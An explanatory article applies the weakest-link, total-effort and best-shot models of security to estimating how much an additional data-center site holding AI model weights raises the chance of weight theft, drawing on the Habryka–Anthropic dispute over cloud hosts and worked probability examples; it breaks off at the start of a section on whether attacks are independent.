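# Weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot models of security, and the risk of adding a site that holds model weights

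## The three models and the fleet they are applied to

Weakest link, total effort and best shot are three models that economists use for protection that depends on several people. In the weakest-link model, a group's safety depends only on its least careful member. In the total-effort model it depends on the sum of everyone's care, and in the best-shot model it depends only on the most careful member. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the weakest-link and best-shot cases in 1983 in a study of public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for them. Flood defense was his main example. Other economists later applied the models to computer security.

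Each data center that runs an AI model holds a copy of it, and a thief who takes any copy has the whole model. When a developer is deciding whether to add a data center, its estimate of how much the risk of theft will grow depends a good deal on which of the three security models it uses. Each of them fits some part of the problem.

### Weights, sites and copies

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good enough, and anyone who has the complete list, suitable software and enough chips can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues, security researchers at the RAND Corporation, on why weights deserve special attention. They are the product of the computing power, collected data and algorithmic improvements that go into a model, and in some cases a thief could use the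 full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. For the most advanced models, that cost runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which also counts protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

Straight after training, there may be very few copies of the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, describes them at that stage as effectively one file on the developer's own premises, which a thief could take before the model has any users. Serving users multiplies the copies. Chips have to calculate with the weights to answer a question, so each group of machines that does this work must hold a copy in memory. A group can handle only so many users at a time, and a developer with millions of users needs a great many groups, more than it can easily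 find room and electricity for in one place. Spreading them across several sites also gives users quicker answers from nearby machines, prevents a power cut in one city from stopping the whole service, and meets the demands of some customers that their data stay in their own country.

A *site* here is a data center, or a separately secured part of one, that holds a usable copy of the weights in order to serve users. An encrypted copy is not usable without the key. A site may have the weights in memory on hundreds of machines, but it counts once because the same guards, staff and network controls protect all of them. Cloud companies sell their services by *region*, a geographic area that may contain several sites. All the sites that hold the same weights make up the *fleet*. The company that runs a site is its *host*, which is often a different company from the developer. Anthropic, for instance,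 spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

A developer cannot undo the theft of its model's weights. A stolen password stops working once the company changes it, but a thief who has copied the weights can run the model on machines the developer does not control, remove any restrictions the developer trained into it, and pass on further copies. Retiring the model does not affect the stolen copy, so the developer can only hope that newer models make the loss matter less over time. This means the first theft does most of the damage, and it hardly matters which site it came from, because the copies are identical. The main concern is therefore the chance that at least one site loses its copy.

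Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies can say how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, and no later confirmed case appears to have become public by early December 2026. Two kinds of incident from 2026 are easy to mistake for weight theft. The outsiders who got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April could use the model but, as far as the reporting shows, did not obtain a copy of its weights (Fortune, 2026). The campaigns described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) used distillation, which extracts a model's abilities from its answers. The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence that weights are safe than it looks, because copying a file leaves the original in place,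 so a victim may never notice, and a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

### An invented fleet

The numbers in this example are invented because the record contains no rate of theft to calculate with. Suppose a developer serves its model from five sites. Each site has two *layers*, defenses that a thief must get past one after the other, such as controls on who may log in to the machines and then limits on how much data can leave the building. Each layer has a 10% chance of failing over a year. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so each site has a 1% yearly chance of having its copy stolen.

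The developer now proposes a sixth site. In one scenario it is as secure as the others, at 1% a year, and in another it is weaker, at 3%, perhaps because its host has never guarded anything so valuable. The goal is to estimate the *marginal risk*, which is how much adding the site changes the yearly chance that somebody steals the weights from anywhere in the fleet.

These figures don't describe any real company, but they are at least compatible with the public record. If all developers together had run their sites for a total of 100 site-years, and every theft had come to light, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no thefts if each site had a 1% yearly chance of theft (0.99^100). With a 3% yearly chance, it would be about 5%. From so short a record, we couldn't distinguish a 1% yearly chance from one several times lower.

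### Anarchia and the city wall

Hirshleifer's 1983 paper begins with an imaginary island, Anarchia, which is circular, low-lying and prone to floods. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post by an economist, retells the story with four landowners, Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn, who each own a slice of the coast and decide how high a dike to build there. If all four build high, the island stays dry. If Carl builds low, the sea comes in over his stretch and floods Andy's land too, however high Andy has built. The protection that everyone gets is therefore the height of the lowest dike, min(x1, ..., xn), where xi is the effort of owner i.

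At the opposite extreme, Hirshleifer put cases in which anyone's effort might secure a single prize for the whole community. This is the best-shot rule, max(x1, ..., xn). A Richmond Fed article explains his categories in connection with defense against asteroids, where everyone is safe once one country's interceptor has knocked the asteroid off course, and other countries' lesser efforts have added nothing. The ordinary case, which economists had usually assumed before 1983, is the plain sum. The article's example is cutting greenhouse gases, where every country's reduction counts toward the same total.

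Hirshleifer (1985), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, is a three-page correction to the 1983 paper, and the mistake it fixes helps show what the weakest-link rule implies. It redraws a diagram for two owners, A and B, with A's contribution on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. Each line joins combinations that an owner likes equally well. Where A's dike is the lower of the two, extra height on B's dike is worth nothing to A, so A's lines there must be vertical. The 1983 paper had drawn them as curves, as if B's extra effort still helped A. The corrected diagram also shows a height beyond which A will never build, whatever B does.

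In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian applied the models to computer systems, where reliability and security depend on teams of programmers and administrators. He illustrated them with a city under attack. In the total-effort model, the city has one wall whose strength depends on the combined work of all the builders. In the weakest-link model, the wall varies in height, and the city's chances depend on the lowest point. In the best-shot model, the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters.

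Varian's formula keeps apart two things that the pictures run together. Each person i chooses an effort xi. A function F combines the efforts into one number, and a second function P turns that number into the probability that the system works. P rises with F, but by less and less. With two people, person i's payoff is

P(F(x1, x2))vi − cixi

where vi is what a working system is worth to that person and ci is the cost of each unit of effort. Everyone benefits from the same P, and each pays for their own x. The three models differ only in F:

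- total effort: F = x1 + x2
- weakest link: F = min(x1, x2)
- best shot: F = max(x1, x2)

The probability that the wall stands can depend heavily on which model applies. In a made-up example, three builders put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9, and the wall stands with probability P(F) = F/(F + 4), which rises and flattens as Varian requires. Under total effort, F is the sum of the efforts, 16, and the probability is 16/20, or 80%. Under weakest link, F is the lowest effort, 2, and the probability is 33%. Under best shot, F is the highest effort, 9, and the probability is 69%.

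If the builder doing the least work goes from 2 units to 3, the probability under total effort rises from 80% to just under 81%. That gain is worth 0.95 but requires spending 1, so the builder stays at 2. Under the weakest link, the same extra unit raises the probability from 33% to 43%, which is worth about 9.5. Under best shot, it doesn't change the probability. The builder at 9 wastes seven units under the weakest link.

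### One scale from the lowest effort to the highest

It would be odd if real defenses obeyed one of these rules exactly, and economists soon looked for something in between. Hirshleifer's correction already has a formula for it. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, give each a multiplier, and add up. If every multiplier is 1, the result is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution gets 1 and the rest get 0, it is the weakest link. With multipliers that fall along the ranking, such as 1, ½ and ¼, the builders at 2, 5 and 9 produce 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. Effort above the minimum still helps, at a discount. (The curved lines of the faulty diagram, Hirshleifer noted, would have been nearer the truth for cases like this.)

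A neater family of formulas, with one dial to turn, comes from Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*. In its simplest form it is

F = (x1^r + x2^r + ... + xn^r)^(1/r)

Economists call this the constant-elasticity form. The number r determines how well one person's effort can substitute for another's. At r = 1 the powers disappear and F is the sum. As r falls toward minus infinity, F approaches the minimum. Dividing every effort by the smallest one shows why. The smallest becomes 1, and the others become numbers above 1, which a large negative power shrinks to almost zero, so only the smallest effort still affects F. Dividing by the largest effort shows in the same way that F approaches the maximum as r rises toward plus infinity.

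There is a wrinkle at r = 0. Any effort raised to a power close to zero is close to 1, so three builders give a sum close to 3, and raising 3 to the enormous power 1/r sends F off to infinity or, if r is slightly negative, down to zero. Cornes and Hartley exclude r = 0 and observe in a footnote that the formula there approaches a product of the efforts, each raised to some power. That needs multipliers on the terms that add up to 1. With three builders, the simplest way is to multiply each term by one third, which also turns the sum at r = 1 into an average. For efforts of 2, 5 and 9 the two versions give:

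| r | Plain formula | Each term multiplied by one third |
|---|---|---|
| toward minus infinity | 2 (the minimum) | 2 (the minimum) |
| −10 | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| −1 | 1.23 | 3.70 |
| toward 0 | no limit | 4.48 |
| 1 | 16 (the sum) | 5.33 (the average) |
| 2 | 10.49 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 8.07 |
| toward plus infinity | 9 (the maximum) | 9 (the maximum) |

The right-hand column rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum, with the average form of total effort in between. The middle column has the same two ends but rises and falls between them, because a sum of three efforts can exceed the largest of them. The choice between sum and average makes little difference while the number of people stays fixed, but it makes a large difference when somebody joins, because a sixth contributor always adds to a sum and can easily lower an average.

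Settings of r below 1 give "weaker-link" cases and settings above 1 give "better-shot" cases. The names come from a literature that doubted whether the extremes were common. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) defines them by where one more unit of effort does the most good, which in a weaker-link case is with the lowest contributor. In its first example, one country contributes 1 unit, another contributes 0, and each gets a benefit of 2. A unit from the idle country raises the benefit to 4, whereas another unit from the active country raises it only to 3. In the better-shot example, the same starting point gives a benefit of 4, and the extra unit is worth more from the active country (7) than from the idle one (6). The paper lists protection against computer viruses as a weaker-link good because a careful user on a network of careless ones still gets a little benefit. Polio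 vaccines are better-shot because the second-best vaccine still helped.

The right-hand column of the table shows the same pattern for the three builders. At r = −1, one more unit from the builder at 2 raises F by 0.96, and one more unit from the builder at 9 raises it by 0.05. At r = 2 the order reverses, and the increases are 0.14 and 0.50 respectively.

For security, the most important value of r may be 0. When r is negative, a single contribution of zero makes F zero, and Cornes and Hartley build this into their definition. One completely open site would then cancel the work done at all the others. When r is between 0 and 1, the open site contributes nothing, but the work at the other sites still counts. The term "weaker link" covers both cases, so a developer with an open site would want to know which one applies.

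Varian remarks that many systems mix the three cases. A fleet of sites does too, so no single setting of r describes it. A thief needs only one site, so the sites are a weakest-link case, like the stretches of Anarchia's coast. Within a site, the thief has to get past every layer, so one layer that holds is enough. This is the best-shot case, like the highest of the city walls. The developer's own security team, whose tools protect every site, adds its work to what each host does locally, as in the total-effort case.

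### How much effort, and how the chances combine

Hirshleifer and Varian wrote their models to explain how much effort people make. In Anarchia, the question is how high the landowners will build. Hirshleifer expected them to build high, since an owner who thinks the other three will build high does best to do the same. But an owner who thinks one of the others will build low does best to build low too and save the money, and *Flooding and the weak link game* reports that people in experiments usually end up at a worse outcome than he predicted. Varian's theorems are also about effort, and concern who free-rides on whom.

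Estimating the marginal risk of a site is a different task. It takes the defenses at each site as given (1%, 1%, 3%) and combines these chances into one for the fleet. The three models are useful here too, as three ways to combine the chances, but they were developed for another purpose and can mislead.

Either question can arise without the other. If the developer owns all five sites and sets their defenses, nobody is choosing how much effort to make in the hope that somebody else will do the work. The question that Varian studied therefore does not arise, but the developer still has to work out the combined risk from five chances of 1%. If five separate hosts run the sites, each may be tempted to economize on security even if they all agree on the arithmetic.

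The phrase "weakest link" is the most likely to cause confusion, because it sounds like an answer to both questions. On Anarchia the sea rises everywhere at once and comes in over the lowest dike, so an islander needs to know only the minimum height. Thieves, however, may try one site or several, and they may fail at the poorly defended site but succeed at a well-defended one. If the worst site in a fleet has a 3% yearly chance of losing its copy, the fleet's chance still depends on how many sites thieves try and on whether their successes have a common cause.

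## Drawing up the fleet: which single failures would lose the weights

Before a developer can estimate how likely it is to lose its weights, it has to list the ways that could happen. That means finding every usable copy and noting what a thief would have to get past to take it. The list can then be drawn as a diagram that shows, for each group of entries, whether the thief needs all of them or only one. Security engineers call this diagram an attack tree. Here it is mainly useful for finding single failures, such as one stolen administrator account, that would be enough to lose the weights.

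### Finding the copies

The copies of the weights on machines that answer users are the easiest to find, though counting even those takes some work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed where it served its models. Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's direct service. Versions of Claude for national security work ran in two classified Amazon clouds. Anthropic also served versions that customers had adapted for their own purposes, and models that only its staff could use.

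Copies that don't serve users are easier to overlook. The master file is in storage, usually with backups. Researchers make copies to experiment on. Training software saves the weights at intervals in case of a crash, and a version from the day before training ended is nearly as useful to a thief as the final one. Engineers make compressed versions that run on cheaper machines. A disk from a broken server may still hold a copy, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists securely destroying old media among the company's controls.

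Product names are a poor guide to where the weights are. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to invited organizations because of its hacking ability, and sold Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, the two have identical weights. Fable 5 has more classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, but a thief who took the weights would not get the classifiers. So every site that serves Fable 5 also holds Mythos 5, and a list of copies by product would show Mythos 5 at far too few sites.

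An encrypted copy goes on the list as "the file and the key". If one key opens copies in several places, the key should appear once, with a line to each copy.

### "Any" between copies, "all" along a route

The diagram joins the copies of the weights with "any one is enough", because an attacker needs to steal only one. It usually joins the layers protecting each copy with "all", because the attacker has to get through every layer to reach that copy.

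In 2025, Anthropic planned for six kinds of attack. Four are ways in: hacking an employee's laptop or phone, tampering with a supplier's software, breaking into an office or coercing staff, and attacking servers in the cloud. The other two are expanding limited access and getting the data out. An outsider must succeed at any one of the first four and then at both of the others. An employee who already has permission to handle the weights needs only to get them out.

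The number of layers therefore depends on the thief, and the developer has to draw the route separately for each kind. For example, the weights of a large model run to terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the places where it keeps them. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about eighteen days at ten megabits per second, which gives the guards a reasonable chance of noticing. The limit is not a layer against a technician who can carry a disk out of the building. A site can also have more than one route to its copy, and a thief then has to get through every layer on only one of them.

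The diagram also needs to show what the sites share, usually encryption keys, administrators whose accounts work everywhere, and software that one team updates for the whole fleet. The test for single failures is then simple but tedious. The analyst assumes each item in turn has failed and checks whether a thief would have a clear route to any copy of the weights.

### The example fleet as a diagram

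In the example fleet, call L1 the failure of the login controls at site 1 and D1 the failure of its limits on outgoing data, and number the other sites in the same way. A thief gets the weights if the following is true:

(L1 and D1) or (L2 and D2) or (L3 and D3) or (L4 and D4) or (L5 and D5)

Each letter stands for one of the 10% failures, and each bracket for a site's 1% chance of losing the weights. The proposed sixth site adds "or (L6 and D6)" to the end. The weaker version could reach 3% if, for example, its login controls failed 30% of the time and its data limits 10%.

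No single letter makes the whole statement true. The thief needs at least two failures, and they have to be at the same site. That holds only while all ten failures are separate, and real sites are rarely so separate. Here are some failures a developer might find if it looked at the same five sites more closely:

| What fails | What the thief still has to beat |
|---|---|
| The login controls at one site | The data limits at that site |
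| An administrator account that opens the logins at all five sites | The data limits at any one of the five |
| The key to an encrypted backup | Whatever guards the backup file |
| A software update that switches off both layers everywhere | Nothing |
| The password to a storage account with an unencrypted backup | Nothing |

The last two are single failures, and they are often easy to fix. If a second person has to approve every update, a thief needs to corrupt or deceive two people instead of one. Anthropic requires a colleague's approval for access to its weights. The employee must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires.

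Shared items also affect the decision to add a site. If site 6 runs the same software as the others, a malicious update would lose the weights with or without it, so adding the site does not create that risk. If site 6 has its own administrators who can also log in to other sites, it adds a risk to the existing five that the bracket (L6 and D6) leaves out.

Leaving an item off the diagram can do more damage than getting a number wrong, since any one route is enough to lose the weights. RAND says in its report on securing model weights that avoiding significant gaps is highly challenging and takes a broad set of security practices.

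### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

A host runs the building and the machines, so it is already past several of the layers that stop an outsider. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued that the developer should count the host itself as a possible thief. He published it in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version then in force, Anthropic undertook to protect the weights of its stronger models against most attackers, a standard it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The list of attackers included corporate espionage teams but left out "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process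 the weights.

Habryka reasoned that the weights had to be in many of the cloud providers' ordinary data centers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude, and Amazon and Google did so in a wide variety of regions. Anthropic probably couldn't see who went near the machines there, and even with cameras and access logs, it could hardly confirm that the host wasn't doctoring the footage or logs. A senior executive at one of these companies could therefore give the company's espionage team practically unlimited physical access. Habryka thought a competent team could then get the weights out of a machine without too much difficulty. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, so he concluded that it was probably breaking its promise.

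His summary was that a developer's weight security is at most as good as its hosts' security. This follows from the "any" rule whenever a host can take a usable copy by itself, because the chance of losing the weights somewhere is at least as high as the chance of losing them at any one host. This is only an upper limit, since a developer with three excellent hosts can still lose the weights through its own staff. The limit would not hold if the developer had a layer at the host's site that the host couldn't remove, and much of the technical argument came to be about such layers.

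Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception everywhere it deployed its models, including cloud environments. The 2025 report supports him on what the rules require, since it says partners must have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton then answered that a May 2025 update, which had widened the exclusion of insiders, dealt with the concern. This second answer rested on Anthropic never having undertaken to stop such a theft, whereas the first had rested on the protections being in place at every host.

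Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, made the second point more fully. He read "insider" as covering people at the hosts, and said his main worry about AI at that level was individuals or small groups of terrorists, who are not the people with the keys to an Amazon data center. Habryka estimated that on this reading the exclusion covered some 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. He had taken the exclusion to mean people with authorized access, whereas the wording was "access to systems that process model weights", and he couldn't say why. By the end, Habryka estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both opportunity and motive.

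Habryka seems to have been right about the wording. Anthropic made the May 2025 exclusion because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "the relatively small number of employees" capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. That phrase is hard to read as a description of staff at three other companies. Another commenter on the post objected that hackers typically get in by taking over an insider's account, so a developer that doesn't defend against its insiders may not be well defended against the criminal gangs it does promise to stop.

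People disagree about whether a host would steal the weights. Karnofsky didn't think the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would agree to it, at least until AI was far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka asked him to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing the weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points likelier to have it, and that the chance of getting caught was under 10%. The theft would then be worth 3% of the company on average (0.3 × 0.1), and would be profitable on average as long as getting caught cost less than 30% of the company's value. Hodak answered that this was a felony for which executives would go to prison, and that nobody would treat it as a business calculation. Habryka replied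 that people at Volkswagen had committed fraud over diesel emissions, and he thought they had less to gain.

He put the chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of the job at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within a year at about 6%. That 6% is large compared with the 1% chance that a site in the example fleet loses its copy. But it is one person's guess, it covers any competitor's weights, not only Anthropic's, and some attempts would fail. He was even less sure of his suspicion that Microsoft's data centers were substantially easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's.

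The most technical reply came from a commenter who described Nitro, the system underneath Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon designed it so that no employee, however senior, can reach a customer's data, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, examined it and found no gaps that would undermine this. On this view, physical access to a server is not enough to get into it. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it, and that Anthropic had published a paper on the protections a data center would need, most of which were not yet standard practice.

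They were partly talking about different thieves. Nitro is good evidence that a dishonest technician at Amazon would fail to steal the weights. It is weaker evidence that Amazon itself would fail, because Amazon designs Nitro. So a host should probably go on the diagram twice, once for employees, who have to get past all its layers of security, and once for management, which could order those layers removed. Management is a shared point of failure for every site the host runs. One more Amazon data center hardly changes the chance that Amazon's management steals the weights, but the first data center run by a new company adds another management that could steal them.

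### What Anthropic commits to now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. The policy no longer lists required controls for future models, an approach Anthropic came to see as too rigid. Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but reserves the right to change the specifics. The more demanding goals are recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For example, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, and controls that would stop a malicious insider with any level of access, including the chief executive.

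One of these recommendations affects the hosts. Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, but if Google and Microsoft joined one, Anthropic could leave their managements off its list of likely thieves.

Karnofsky had said he would press for clearer wording on insiders. But in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again counted corporate espionage among the threats it defends against and again excluded insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights, without making clear whether a host's executives are insiders. The scope was the same in August, according to rud.is, and Anthropic added that no leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. It also said that protecting weights gets harder over time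 because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security is of uneven maturity, which is the same concern that a weaker sixth site raises.

Critics of Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy doubt that it binds the company to much. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and also judges whether the argument is good. A published policy therefore can't replace a list of the security layers at each site.

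### Counting regions

Outsiders can see the regions in which a cloud company offers a model, though not the developer's list of sites. In *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, describes querying Amazon's cloud, AWS, one region at a time. On July 1, 2026, it found Claude Fable 5 active in five regions: Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo. Three weeks earlier, the model had been active only in Northern Virginia and Stockholm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are available in more than 25 AWS regions, according to AInauten's *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, a summary of an AWS announcement.

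An AWS region may offer a model without holding a copy of it, so GPT-5.6 does not necessarily have five times as many copies on AWS as Fable 5. AWS distinguishes the source region, where a customer's request enters the system, from the destination regions, where machines may answer it. HKU SPACE's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces AWS's explanation. Only the answering machines need the weights. When Classmethod tested Fable 5's routing within the United States, the requests could go to three regions.

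Global routing can send requests to a large number of regions. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* lists all of AWS's commercial regions as destinations, and another edition of the page notes that a model's list can change as AWS adds regions. A listed region may answer requests, but its machines don't necessarily have the weights loaded at any given moment. Customers have some reason to choose global routing, since AWS offers it for OpenAI's models at a lower price than keeping requests within one region or one part of the world, according to *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026).

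Each AWS region has at least three "availability zones", which are groups of one or more data centers with separate power and networks. A model might run in one zone or in all of them, and the public lists don't show which. The lists also cover only one cloud, while Claude runs on three as well as on Anthropic's direct service. An outsider can therefore learn from public documents roughly where a model is sold, but has to guess how many sites hold its weights.

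### Mistakes that show up later

The developer can do the count properly because it knows where it sent the weights, but even it can easily make some errors. These tend to stay hidden until somebody has done all the arithmetic or a thief finds them.

A forgotten copy can add more risk than all the listed sites combined. Suppose a researcher at the example developer left an unencrypted copy in a storage account two years ago, behind one password, with a 10% yearly chance of theft. The five official sites together have at most a 5% yearly chance. The forgotten copy is then the most likely way for the developer to lose its model, and until someone deletes it, whether site 6 adds 1% or 3% matters little.

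Confusing regions with sites can make the estimate too high or too low. If the proposed "sixth site" is really a sixth region with three data centers, each with its own guards and network controls and each as secure as the existing sites, the region has just under a 3% chance of losing a copy (1 − 0.99^3), assuming the three fail independently. This is as bad as the weaker site. If the proposal is only to accept requests from a sixth region and answer them on the existing machines, it adds no copy.

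The hardest mistake to spot is counting two layers as separate when they share a password. Suppose each layer at site 1 still fails in 10% of years, but in 2% of years both fail because someone steals a password that opens both, and the thief gets the weights. In the other 98% of years, each layer has an 8.2% chance (8 in 98) of failing for its own reasons, so both do so in about 0.65% of all years. The site's yearly chance of losing its copy is therefore about 2.65%, compared with the 1% calculated for two separate layers. You could not see this from either layer's record alone, since each still fails one year in ten.

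Anthropic has had a failure of this kind, though it didn't involve weights. For nearly a year, until April 2026, one setting exempted about 50,000 outside contractors giving feedback on its models from the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. According to rud.is's account of the company's August report, the same setting also switched off the log of requests the classifiers would have flagged, which might have exposed the gap.

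## Estimating the risk of a new site with the weakest-link model

Once the developer has listed its copies, it needs a number for what a sixth site would add. The saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link seems to supply one, since a thief needs the weights from only one site. But at least three calculations go by that name. They differ in how many sites thieves try and in how much the developer knows about its own sites, and for the example fleet their answers are far apart (the additions are in percentage points a year):

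| | Risk with five sites | Added by a sixth site as good as the rest | Added by a 3% site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, at the worst site | 1.00% | 0 | 2.00 |
| The same, but the developer doesn't know which site is worst | 1.67% | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| An independent attempt at every site | 4.90% | 0.95 | 2.85 |

### One attempt, at the worst site

The strictest version is the closest to the formula in Varian, where reliability is P(min(x1, x2)) and only the lower effort counts. A thief knows how good the defenses are at every site, goes to the worst one and tries nowhere else. The fleet's risk is then the largest risk at any site:

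R = max(p1, p2, ..., pn)

Here p_i is the chance that a thief who tries site i during the year gets the weights. With five sites at 1% each, R is 1%. Adding a sixth site at 1% leaves R unchanged, because the thief still makes one attempt with the same chance of success. If the sixth site is at 3% instead, the thief targets it, so R rises to 3% and the marginal risk is 2 percentage points.

Taken literally, the model has some odd consequences. Adding fifty more sites at 1% would also leave the risk unchanged. Once the 3% site has joined, further spending on the other five doesn't reduce the risk, because nobody attacks them, while bringing the new site down to 1% removes all the added risk. A developer who believed this would inspect each new site carefully but never worry about how many sites it had.

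The strict version fits a thief who can make only one attempt, such as a gang with enough money to bribe a single technician, or a team whose trick stops working once somebody notices it. The thief also has to know which site is worst. Public documents don't show how well each site guards its machines, so the thief would need inside information or would have to scout the sites, and thorough scouting is hard to tell apart from trying every site.

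### When the developer doesn't know which site is worst

A developer rarely has exact risk figures for its sites, particularly those it rents. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, lists rented chips and shared data centers among the reasons serving is a high-risk phase for weights. The developer might know that its sites' average risk is about 1% but not which sites are riskier than others.

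*Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game* (Grossklags and Johnson, 2009) examines how this kind of limited information affects the security choices of people on a shared network. The case here is simpler because only the thief makes a choice, and the thief has scouted the sites and knows more about them than the developer does.

Suppose that each site's risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2%. The thief again finds the worst site and tries only that one. The average site is still at 1%, but the thief isn't attacking an average site. The chance that all n sites lie below some level x is (x/2%)^n, and from this one can work out the average risk at the worst of them:

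expected worst = 2% × n/(n + 1)

If you drop n points at random on a line, they cut it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the highest point is on average one piece below the top. The riskiest of five sites therefore has an average risk of five sixths of 2%, or 1.67%. With six sites, the figure is six sevenths of 2%, or 1.71%, so the sixth site adds about 0.05 percentage points.

The added risk is small because the sixth site has only a one-in-six chance of being the worst, and when it is, it exceeds the old worst by 0.29 points on average. If the developer knows that the sixth site is at 3%, higher than any of the other five could be, the thief will certainly go there, and the marginal risk is 3 − 1.67 = 1.33 points. The strict version gave 2 points for the same site because it put the old fleet's risk at the developer's 1% average instead of 1.67%. The new fleet's risk is 3% in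 both versions.

Finding the worst existing site matters more here than turning away a new one. If the developer could identify the worst of its five sites and bring it up to the standard of the second worst, the expected risk would fall from 1.67% to 1.33%. That reduction is seven times the increase from adding the sixth site.

The 0.05 depends heavily on the 2% ceiling, though, and real sites may not have one. Suppose instead that the risks follow an exponential distribution with the same 1% average, so that nearly two thirds of sites are below 1% but one in twenty is above 3%. The expected highest risk is then 2.28% for five sites and 2.45% for six. The sixth site now adds 0.17 points, three and a half times as much as before, even though its average risk is the same. Anthropic describes its newer computing providers as being of uneven maturity, which sounds more like this second case.

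### When thieves try every site

The third calculation drops the assumption of a single attempt. Suppose that over the year thieves try every site, and that success at one has nothing to do with success at another. The weights are safe only if all the sites hold, so

R = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

With n equally secure sites, the risk becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the example fleet, the probability that none of the five sites is breached is 0.99^5 = 95.10%, so the risk is 4.90%.

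Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a formula of the same shape. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets past n defenses, each of which fails with probability p, as

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With two layers that each fail 10% of the time and five attacks, one per site, the formula gives the same 4.90%. When the risks are small, L is close to N × p^n, which is 5% here. This approximation is slightly too high because it counts a year with thefts at two sites twice.

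The marginal risk follows in two steps. Before the new site opens, the fleet gets through the year safely with probability 1 − R. Afterwards it needs the new site to hold as well, so if that site's risk is q, the probability of a safe year is (1 − R)(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other leaves

marginal risk = q(1 − R)

The new site adds to the fleet's risk only in years when none of the old sites would have been breached, which has a probability of 95.10%. If the new site's annual risk is 1%, its marginal risk is 1% × 95.10%, or 0.95 percentage points, and the fleet's risk rises to 5.85%. If its annual risk is 3%, its marginal risk is 2.85 points, and the fleet's risk rises to 7.75%.

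The factor 1 − R shrinks slowly as the fleet grows, so each new site adds slightly less risk than the last. With a 1% annual risk at each site, the tenth site adds 0.91 percentage points and the fiftieth adds 0.61. The addition falls to half a point only at the seventieth site, and by then thieves would steal the weights in about half of all years. A later site adds less only because the weights are more likely to have been stolen already, so the smaller addition is a weak argument for building it.

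### How independent are the attempts?

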